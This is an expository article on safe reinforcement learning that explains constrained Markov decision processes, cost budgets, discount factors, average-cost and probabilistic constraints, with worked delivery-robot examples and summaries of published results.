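# Cumulative risk in safe reinforcement learning: cost budgets, discounting and planning horizons

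## What does it mean to limit an agent's risk over time?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some kind of harm within bounds while it learns, after it has learned, or both. A robot or a vehicle makes thousands of decisions, most of which carry only a little danger. So a safety requirement needs a rule for adding up these small dangers and a period over which to add them. The usual choice is a budget, an upper limit on the total harm that the program causes on average.

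The term "safe reinforcement learning" covers more than cost budgets. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings of it in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for people to intervene. A budget by itself addresses only the constraints, so a robot can stay within its budget while pursuing the wrong goal.

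### The constrained Markov decision process

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of the environment (such as the agent's location and the obstacles in its way) and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking actions, which may be partly random. Each step also yields a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task, and a cost c, a nonnegative number that measures unsafe behaviour.

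For example, a delivery robot might choose at every step between driving fast and driving slowly. A fast step earns a reward of 2 and has an expected cost of 1, because the robot sometimes bumps into things. A slow step earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 0. The options, rewards and expected costs are the same at every step, whatever happened before.

One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps over which reward or cost counts is the horizon, T. Some tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum over infinitely many steps may be infinite. The common remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward or cost t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value, and the weights of all steps add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, the effective horizon. Because chance affects each run, the same policy produces different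 totals in different runs. The expectation, written E, is the average of those totals, weighted by their probabilities.

With these pieces the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, takes two lines:

> maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
>
> subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Both sums start at t = 0, and d is the budget. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A problem can have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget.

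Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the budget d is 4. A robot that always drives fast collects a reward of 20 and incurs a cost of 10. One that always drives slowly collects 10 at no cost. If the robot must follow the same rule at every step, the best it can do within the budget is to drive fast with probability 0.4, for a reward of 14 and a cost of exactly 4. An ordinary Markov decision process of this kind has an optimal policy without randomness, but adding a constraint can make randomness necessary. The 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if at least one policy meets all M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness would. The robot has one constraint, and its best policy uses two actions, fast and slow, instead of one.

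The formula comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning, where a manager might want to minimise total cost while keeping shortages below a given number. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed how to treat Markov decision problems with a finite horizon as linear programs, in which one maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. A side constraint is then one more inequality, whereas dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards from the last step, works poorly with many side constraints. The field still cites Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the framework. In it, a controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Costs in this framework can represent danger as well as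 quantities like these.

Linear programming works when the number of states is finite and the model of the environment is known. Neither condition holds when a neural network steers a simulated walking robot. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues brought CMDPs into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, with an algorithm designed to keep the policy close to its limits at every update. Two years later, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches safe reinforcement learning through CMDPs and cost budgets.

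### Why cost stays apart from reward

A designer could drop the constraint and instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost. For the delivery robot, a fast step is then worth 2 − λ and a slow step is worth 1. The robot always drives fast if λ is below 1 and never does if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, so no value of λ guarantees the cost of 4 that the designer wants.

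Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example that behaves even worse. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty coefficient on sin x is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At exactly 1 the two extremes tie, so no coefficient gives the right answer. This happens because the problem is not convex. In a convex problem (one whose curves do not bulge upward), the right coefficient does recover the constrained solution, provided somebody knows it.

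*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It cannot stay at the base for two steps in a row, and it must pass through the base to change regions. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin to choose each move, which gives it a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that it maximizes a reward of 1 for each step at the base and some fixed amount for each step in either region. If the regions give less reward than the base, the agent returns to the base every second step, leaving only half its time for the regions when they need two thirds. If they give more, it does best to stay in one region. If the two regions give different rewards, it visits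 only the better-rewarded one. If all three places give the same reward, all policies tie, as with the robot.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes work. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the right fine from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. Too low a fine leads to unsafe behaviour, and too high a fine may keep the agent from learning anything. Ramirez and colleagues report that, for a neural network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero,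 finding a good enough penalty coefficient took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one.

They also argue that budgets improve accountability, because a budget is a claim that an outsider can check. Raising a budget visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. For safety, this is probably their most important argument, since it would hold even if the right coefficient were easy to find.

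Penalizing only the excess over the budget is a better idea, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt it from their criticism. The robot gains one unit of reward per unit of cost, so a penalty of more than 1 per unit of excess stops it at a cost of exactly 4. This works because the penalty has a sharp corner at the budget. With a smooth penalty of ρ times the square of the excess, the robot settles at a cost of 4 + 1/(2ρ), which is 4.5 for ρ = 1 and 4.05 for ρ = 10, but never exactly 4. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer training method for CMDPs, notes that smooth penalties typically become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients make training noisier and the agent overly cautious.

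Ray and colleagues address a more basic objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function. A mistake there makes the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward would, so constraints may only move the problem. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward, and that "do not strike a human" carries over from one job to the next better than a reward for assembling widgets does. The claim about carrying over is plausible, but it is a conjecture. Their argument is stronger when they note that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which a further cut in cost makes nobody meaningfully safer. A designer can set a cost budget at that point, while a weighted sum of reward and cost has no natural place to specify it.

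The case for constraints also has limits. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better when a quantity is only a preference. And the CMDP formula defines which policies are acceptable, but an agent also needs a suitable algorithm to keep its policy acceptable while it is still learning.

### What the formula leaves open

Two engineers can both write down "expected cumulative cost at most 4" and mean quite different things.

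The same formula can be used with different definitions of cost. In the Safety Gym experiments, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a step spent touching a fragile vase counts the same as a step spent in a danger zone. For an electric car that must reach a charging station, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define the cost as the energy used and the budget as the charge left in the battery.

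The number of steps matters as much. A budget of 4 lets the delivery robot drive fast for 40% of a ten-step round, but for only 0.4% of a thousand-step shift. Ray and colleagues add up costs over one episode without discounting, while Achiam and colleagues use a discounted sum over an infinite run. A third option is to limit the average cost per step. A limit of 0.4 would let the robot drive fast for 40% of the steps in a run of any length.

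Cost can have a discount factor, γ_c, separate from the one for reward, which sets how much later steps count. A collision at the end of the episode counts as much as one at the start if γ_c is 1, and less if γ_c is lower.

Finally, the total varies from run to run, so the limit has to apply to some statistic of it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common versions of the limit. Below, P stands for probability, δ for a small permitted probability, and dₜ for a limit that may change from step to step.

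| What the designer limits | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[ Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d |
| Average discounted count of visits to unsafe states | E[ Σ γ_cᵗ · 1(sₜ unsafe) ] ≤ d |
| Chance of entering an unsafe state at any time (a joint chance constraint) | P( sₜ unsafe for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ |
| Average cost at each step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Total cost in every run | P( Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 |
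| Cost at each step in every run, fixed limit | P( cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 for every t |
| Cost at each step in every run, changing limit (such as a speed limit along a road) | P( cₜ ≤ dₜ ) = 1 for every t |

Limits on the variance of the return are useful in finance. Some designers limit the probability that the total cost passes a threshold, or the cost's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is its average over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

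In the delivery robot example, this choice affects how many fast steps the robot may take. The example specifies only that a fast step has an average cost of 1. Every fast step might cause a scratch with a cost of 1, or one in a hundred might end in a crash with a cost of 100. Suppose the robot makes a ten-step round with a budget of 4 and no discounting, and fixes its number of fast steps in advance. A limit on the average cost allows four fast steps in both cases. A limit on every run allows four if the harm is scratches, but none if it is crashes. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of going over budget, the robot may take four fast steps if the harm is scratches and five if it is crashes, because five fast steps lead to a crash only 4.9% of the time.

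Wachi and colleagues note that limiting cost in every run usually gives more safety and less reward than limiting the average cost. Yet about half of the algorithms in their survey limit the average total cost, and only two limit the total in every run. Much of the reason is that averages are easier to work with. They can be added, so when reward and cost share a discount factor, an algorithm can combine them into one weighted sum and maximise it with ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

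## What does a discount factor do to a cost budget?

A limit of 25 on cumulative cost can be strict, loose or have no effect, depending on the discount factor. Wachi and colleagues therefore define a constraint on average total cost by its cost function, limit and discount factor together. If reward and cost have different discount factors, the one for cost matters here. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) points out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the sum it applies to, and that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted total for the episode. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) limits the undiscounted cost of an episode to 25, although its value functions learn from discounted targets.

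### The total weight of all steps

The weights in a discounted sum add up to S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = S − 1, so S = 1/(1−γ). This total, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If the run stops after T steps, the total weight is (1−γᵀ)/(1−γ).

A discount factor γ gradually reduces the weight of later costs, with no cutoff. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and all later steps carry 37%. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a formula for how many steps to count before the rest hardly matter. It applies to costs as well as rewards. If no step costs more than 1, everything from step τ onward adds at most γ^τ/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 drops below 0.1 at step 688. In an episode of 1,000 steps,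 the agent could therefore incur a cost of 1 at every one of the last 312 steps and raise its discounted cost by less than 0.1.

### Converting one budget into another

Converting between undiscounted and discounted totals is easy when the cost is steady. An agent with an average cost of 0.025 per step has an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps. Its discounted total is 0.025 times the total weight, or about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a paper on a training method for safety constraints, uses this formula to turn a permitted rate of dangerous actions into a discounted limit. At γ = 0.99, a rate of 0.1 per step becomes a limit of 10, which corresponds to 100 dangerous actions over 1,000 steps at a steady rate.

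The table applies the formula to a run of 1,000 steps with a steady cost.

| γ | Weight of a cost at step 500 | Discounted total, if the undiscounted total is 25 | Undiscounted total, if the discounted total is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 15.8 | 39.5 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 25 | 25 |

Applying the limit of 25 from an undiscounted benchmark to a discounted sum at γ = 0.99 makes the limit ten times looser. At γ = 0.9, if a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so every policy meets the limit.

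*Feasible Actor-Critic* explicitly assumes that costs are spread evenly over the run. When they are not, there is no single conversion factor. At γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps at the start of the episode have a discounted cost of 22.2, while the same 25 at the end have a discounted cost of 0.0012. A training algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward within the limit, so it may well find one that takes its unsafe steps late in the episode. A discounted limit of 2.5, which the designer intended to allow 25 unsafe steps, also permits 633 if they are the last 633 steps of the episode.

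A designer can protect late steps by shrinking the budget, but it has to shrink a lot. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition for keeping the chance of leaving a safe set below δ up to a chosen step T. The condition amounts to a limit of γᵀδ on the discounted expected number of unsafe steps. For δ = 5%, T = 500 and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.0003. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 would give the same guarantee.

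### Safe at first, unsafe for ever

The delivery robot from the earlier example has γ = 0.9 and a budget of 4. If it drives slowly for nine steps and then fast forever, its first cost has a weight of 0.9⁹, and the discounted total is 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. The plan fits the budget even though its undiscounted cost grows by 1 with every fast step, without limit.

It also earns nearly as much as the best policy. Compared with a slow step, a fast step adds one unit of reward and one of cost, and both have the same discount factor, so every plan with a discounted cost of 4 earns a discounted reward of 14. At least three very different plans do this:

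- drive fast with probability 0.4 at every step, for ever;
- drive slowly for eight steps, drive fast on the ninth with probability 0.29, and drive fast at every step after that;
- drive fast for four steps, drive fast on the fifth with probability 0.86, and never do so again.

The last plan has fewer than five fast steps in the robot's whole life and the second has fewer than nine slow steps, but the CMDP ranks the two plans equally.

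A policy that looks only at the current state could not count to nine in the toy example, because the robot has only one state. If the route instead starts with nine steps along an empty corridor and continues on a busy street, such a policy can go slowly in the corridor and fast in the street, with exactly the same costs. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) criticises discounted costs more generally for steering training towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

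### Discounting as a chance that the run ends

There is a reading of γ under which none of this is a mistake. Suppose that after each step the run ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent has done. The probability that step t takes place at all is then γᵗ, so its cost adds γᵗ times its expected value to the expected total. If N is the random number of steps in the run, then

> E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ] = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

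where the sum on the right runs over all steps from t = 0. A discounted budget is thus a budget on ordinary, undiscounted cost up to a random stopping time. The average length of a run is 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon again. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, accordingly treats the discount factor as a model of how long a process lives.

For the robot with the nine-step plan, 39% of runs reach the tenth step. These runs last ten more steps on average, all of them fast, so the average across all runs is 3.9 fast steps. The plan stays within the budget if the robot's shifts actually end this way, but exceeds it if the robot works all day.

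The algebra is simple but easy to get wrong. Paternain and colleagues derive the same equivalence with an extra factor of 1−γ. They use the probability that the run stops exactly at step t, which is γᵗ(1−γ), when they should use the probability that it is still going. At γ = 0.99 the two versions differ by a factor of 100, so a budget carried over from one to the other would be wrong by the same factor.

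*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. If γ is the chance that the process continues after each decision, then γ ≈ 0.999998 and the average life is 56 years. *Feasible Actor-Critic* used 0.99 in its experiments. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 0.99 would mean an average life of ten seconds. A value like that may be useful in training, but it is seldom a forecast of when the task will end.

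The reading also requires that the agent's actions do not affect when the run ends. Dewanto and Gallagher mention a person switching off a robot and an engine failing in bad weather as cases that fit, and warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the ending depends on states or actions. This is a particular problem for safety, because a crash often ends the run and the agent's driving affects how soon it crashes.

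Finally, the designer has to know the stopping rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the weights for a continuous-time process whose rate is unknown. If the uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution (a standard choice for positive quantities) with parameters a and b, the weight at time t is 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ. With a = 2 and b = 200, the rate averages 1% per step, about the same as γ = 0.99, but a cost at step 500 has a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.007. The weight is higher because a run that has already lasted 500 steps probably has a low stopping rate. Uncertainty about the stopping rate is therefore a reason to give late harm more weight than the usual formula does. In a related result, Shwartz proves that a weighted sum of discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, generally describes a process about which the controller has only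 partial information.

### Budgets without discounting

The simplest alternative is to add up the costs over a fixed number of steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) discounts the reward but puts the budget on the plain sum of costs over T steps. Harm then counts the same whether it happens early or late in the episode. The sum leaves out harm after the last step, such as a fire exit that stays blocked because a robot parked in front of it at the end of its shift. If a crash ends the episode early, the sum also leaves out any costs that would have come later, so the designer has to give the crash itself a large enough cost.

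A fixed horizon also makes the agent's problem harder, because the best action usually depends on the time left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the last seconds of the game. With a discounted infinite sum, the remaining horizon is the same at every step, so a policy that doesn't depend on time can be optimal.

Another option is to add up costs forever without discounting, which works if the costs eventually stop. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studies such budgets for a class of processes that includes discounted ones as a special case. A discounted process can be put in this form by adding a cost-free terminal state that it enters with probability 1−γ at each step. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* counts costs until the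 process enters a given set of states, as when a route reaches its destination. This kind of budget counts all harm, however late it occurs. But in a task that never ends, a robot that drives fast once in every thousand steps has the same infinite total cost as one that always drives fast.

### Long-run averages

For continuing tasks, the designer can limit the average cost per step, which is the undiscounted cost of the first T steps divided by T, as T goes to infinity. The designer then doesn't have to choose a horizon or a discount factor. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that should use little power while keeping the average delay below a limit.

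Multiplying a discounted sum of costs by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average of the cost per step, because the weights then add up to 1. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state their budgets in this form, in which the robot's budget of 4 at γ = 0.9 becomes 0.4. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) leaves the factor out and uses the same letter for the average and discounted limits, though for a steady cost the discounted limit has to be 1/(1−γ) times the average one.

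As γ approaches 1, the weighted average cost of any fixed policy approaches its long-run average cost. For the nine-step plan, the weighted average is (1−γ) × γ⁹/(1−γ) = γ⁹, which is 0.39 at γ = 0.9, 0.91 at 0.99 and 0.99 at 0.999, approaching the long-run average of 1. With a limit of 0.4 per step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 rules the plan out.

A plan that delays fast driving for longer can still meet the discounted limit. At γ = 0.99, the robot can drive slowly for 92 steps and then fast forever, with a weighted average of 0.397. At γ = 0.999, it needs 916 slow steps. Such a plan exists for every γ below 1, so a policy can meet a discounted limit and still break the corresponding limit on the long-run average, as Yu and colleagues note.

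How large the error is depends on how long the policy takes to settle down. An expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to David Blackwell's work of 1962 gives, for γ close to 1,

> (1−γ) × discounted cost ≈ average cost + (1−γ) × bias

where the bias is the total amount by which the early costs exceed the long-run average. The nine-step plan skips nine units of cost, so its bias is −9, and the formula predicts 0.91 at γ = 0.99, as above. A discounted limit is a good stand-in for an average one if the effective horizon is much longer than any such opening phase. That helps only if somebody knows how long the opening phase is. Results in training can disappoint as well: Agnihotri and colleagues report that constrained policy optimization, which was built for discounted costs, does not perform well on average-cost problems even with a large discount factor.

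Average budgets, by contrast, ignore early costs. A robot that drives fast for its first million steps and slowly ever after has a long-run average cost of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that average reward likewise ignores whatever the agent earns in states it visits only for a while. They add that in a task with an end, which theorists usually model as a final state where nothing more happens, the average is zero under every policy. An average budget over an infinite run therefore can't limit the cost of a single delivery.

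### Why designers discount anyway

Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and also makes learning easier. Many algorithms start from a guess of the future cost or reward from each state and improve it in repeated sweeps. With a discount factor γ, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the estimates converge from any starting point. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the basic version of this method may not converge for averages. They add that discounted theory holds for any pattern of movement between states, while algorithms for averages must assume or estimate whether the process can get stuck in separate groups of states. A shorter effective horizon also makes estimates from sampled runs less noisy but adds some bias.

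These benefits shrink as γ rises. By the bound above, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial value takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. This gives engineers a practical reason, unrelated to safety, to prefer a low γ.

Dewanto and Gallagher separate discount factors that belong to the problem from those that belong only to the solution method. They put random endings and the time value of money in the first group. The distinction probably matters more for costs than for rewards. A repair bill is cheaper if it comes later, because money earns interest in the meantime, but an injury is just as bad if it comes later. If γ is there only to help the algorithm, the budget should not depend on it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests a way to do this when the risk is the probability of reaching an error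 state. The agent learns with a discounted risk, which gives more weight to errors in the near future, but compares the undiscounted risk with the limit. This requires two risk estimates for every state, which is not a major problem according to the paper.

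## Does a budget on expected cost limit the chance of an accident?

A designer may care less about the average number of unsafe steps than about the chance that an episode contains any. A policy can meet a budget of 25 expected unsafe steps per episode and still have an accident in every episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider such budgets a poor fit for self-driving cars, where even one collision is unacceptable. But a budget does limit the chance of an accident if it is well below 1 and later steps are not discounted.

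### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If the run never ends, failure is certain. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that under mild assumptions no system stays safe forever, which is why designers of systems that run indefinitely often limit the risk of each step separately.

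A discounted sum gives a much lower number. Let the cost be 1 at a failure, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Write p for the chance of failure at each step and Q for the expected discounted cost. With probability p, the agent fails now and pays 1. With probability 1−p, it survives and is in the same position one step later, where its expected cost is again Q but has the weight γ. So

> Q = p + γ(1−p)Q, which gives Q = p / (1 − γ(1−p))

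For p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.001/0.01099, or about 9%. The table compares it with the real chance of failure. The third column assumes that the run continues after an unsafe step.

| Risk per step | Chance of failure within 1,000 steps | Expected unsafe steps in 1,000 | Discounted failure sum at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1 | 9.1% |
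| 1% | 99.996% | 10 | 50% |

The 9% is the correct probability of failure for a run that has a 1% chance of stopping after each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, for any pattern of risk, the discounted sum equals the chance of failure within h steps, averaged over all values of h with less weight on larger h. The chance of failure over exactly 100 steps, the effective horizon at γ = 0.99, is similar, at 9.5%.

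The difference matters because some training methods use the discounted sum as their measure of risk. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) and *MESA* (2021) train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates this sum for each state and action, so that the agent can avoid actions whose estimate is too high. *MESA* trains its critic with the recursion above. If γ is 0.99 and the threshold is 10%, an agent with a steady risk of 0.11% per step stays under the threshold but fails in 67% of 1,000-step episodes. Holding the failure rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.5%.

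### From an expected count to a probability

Real risks vary from step to step, and one unsafe step often leads to another. A simple bound covers these cases too. Number the steps from 0 to T, as Chen and colleagues do, so that an episode has T+1 steps. Let Uₜ be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let A be 1 if the episode contains any unsafe step and 0 otherwise. In a safe episode, A and the sum of the Uₜ are both 0. In an unsafe one, A is 1 and the sum is at least 1. So A never exceeds the sum, and the same holds for their averages:

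> P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[ U₀ + U₁ + … + U_T ]

This is the union bound (Boole's inequality), which holds even if the steps are not independent. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes it as the historical way to handle limits on the risk of a whole run, and notes that recent work in constrained reinforcement learning still relies on it or assumes that no violations occur after a known step.

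The probability of an accident is also at least the expected count divided by T+1, because an episode cannot have more than T+1 unsafe steps. For a 1,000-step episode with an expected count of 1, the probability can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one episode in a thousand is unsafe at every step and the rest have no unsafe steps, and 100% if every episode has exactly one unsafe step. With independent steps it is 63%, as above.

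To keep the chance of an accident at or below δ, it is enough to limit the expected count to δ. Paternain and colleagues express this as a limit on the average share of safe steps, and Chen and colleagues adopt the same conversion:

> E[ (number of safe steps) / (T+1) ] ≥ 1 − δ/(T+1)

For δ = 5% and 1,000 steps, 99.995% of steps must be safe on average. That is a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, 500 times stricter than a budget of 25. Requiring only that 95% of steps be safe would be a serious mistake, because it allows 50 unsafe steps in every episode. Paternain and colleagues point out that this condition is necessary for 95% safety but not sufficient.

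The converse fails, because a policy can keep the chance of an accident below δ and still exceed the converted limit. Suppose a robot enters a danger zone in 1% of episodes and needs ten steps to get out. Its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1, twice the budget of 0.05. In general, this expected number is the probability of an unsafe episode times the average number of unsafe steps in those episodes, so the converted limit is too strict by a factor of that average.

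If each episode incurs a cost only for its first unsafe step, the factor is 1, and the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of an accident. This happens automatically when a crash ends the episode. The undiscounted risk of reaching an error state, mentioned earlier, is the same quantity.

### How much reward the conversion gives up

Since the converted limit rules out some acceptable policies, it can cost reward. Chen and colleagues prove that

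> reward lost ≤ λ δ T/(T+1)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the converted problem. It measures how much extra reward the agent could earn per unit if the designer slightly relaxed the limit on the share of safe steps.

The proof compares the converted limit, 1−δ/(T+1), with the weaker limit, 1−δ. Every policy with at most a δ chance of an accident has an average share of safe steps of at least 1−δ, so the best of these policies can't earn more reward than the best policy under the weaker limit. Moving from the converted limit to the weaker one relaxes the limit by δT/(T+1). Each equal step of relaxation adds no more reward than the one before, so the full change adds at most λδT/(T+1). The theorem assumes that the neural network or other model used for the agent's policy can represent every possible policy. Otherwise the bound needs an error term.

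The bound can be very loose. Suppose the delivery robot makes a ten-step round, with a 1% chance of a crash at each fast step and a δ of 5%. The converted limit allows five fast steps on average, for a reward of 15. A direct limit on the probability of a crash allows a reward of about 15.35, so the conversion reduces the reward by 0.35. One more fast step adds 1 to the reward and lowers the average share of safe steps by 0.001, so λ is 1,000 and the bound on the reduction is 45, although the reward for a ten-step round can't exceed 20.

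Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound may be conservative. It may not vanish as δ approaches zero, because λ depends on δ and may grow as the requirement gets stricter. In a navigation task with a well-suited type of policy, the bound shrank at higher levels of safety, but it did not in another version of the task with a cruder type of policy.

### What happened in the experiments

Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal past five obstacles, requiring a 99.9% probability of safety for each obstacle. By the union bound, this guarantees at least 99.5% for all five. Average safety reached the required level after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. The multipliers, which serve as penalty weights, ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. With a fixed weight of 1.128 for every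 obstacle, the agent missed the required safety. With 2.835 for every obstacle, it was safe but earned less reward.

On three tasks, Chen and colleagues compared limits on expected cost with direct limits on the probability of an accident. In one, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the target was for 95% of episodes to be safe. The other two, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, come from Safety Gym.

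| Task and measure | No constraint | Limit on expected cost | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 93.3% or 95.3%, depending on the training method |
| PointGoal1, safety | 80.59% | 89.39% | 94.30% |
| PointGoal1, return | 14.79 | 5.63 | 6.76 |
| CarGoal1, safety | 79.88% | 89.38% | 99.06% |
| CarGoal1, return | 17.65 | 7.85 | 14.62 |

The direct limit was safer in every comparison, and in Safety Gym it also earned more reward. This is consistent with the theory, but the theory does not fully explain it. Any policy that meets the converted limit is safe in at least 95% of episodes, so if the lander was safe in only 89.0%, training either missed that limit or used a looser one.

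The CarGoal1 result may depend on a single bad run. The ten policies trained with a limit on expected cost had an average safety of 89.38%, with a standard deviation of 29.81 points. Nine policies with a safety of about 99.3% and one with a safety of zero would give almost exactly these numbers. In Safety Gym, policies under the two kinds of limit were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit.

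### What discounting does to the guarantee

The conversion uses an undiscounted count. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains of the guarantee if the designer discounts both the count and the budget:

> E[ Σ γᵗ Uₜ ] ≤ δ/(T+1) × Σ γᵗ

Both sums run from t = 0 to T. With γ = 1, this is the limit from before. With γ below 1, the last step has the smallest weight, γᵀ, so the undiscounted count is at most the discounted count divided by γᵀ. Together with the union bound, this gives

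> P(any unsafe step) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1−γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T+1)(1−γ)γᵀ)

The factor κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. The designer wanted a probability of at most δ, so the error is δ(κ−1). Mestres and colleagues show that this error is at most δT(1−γ)/(2γᵀ), which they summarise as order δT(1−γ).

That summary holds for a fixed T as γ approaches 1, but it can mislead at ordinary discount factors. For T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed limit on the probability is 5.3% at γ = 0.9999 and 8.6% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,314, so the limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. The expression δT(1−γ) is only 0.5 here because it omits division by γᵀ, about 0.00004.

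As with other discounted budgets, a policy can stay within this one by taking its risks late. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is unsafe on each of the last 77 steps of every episode still meets the limit.

Mestres and colleagues restore the full guarantee by dividing the permitted rate of unsafe steps, δ/(T+1), by κ. The new rate is

> δγᵀ(1−γ) / (1−γᵀ⁺¹)

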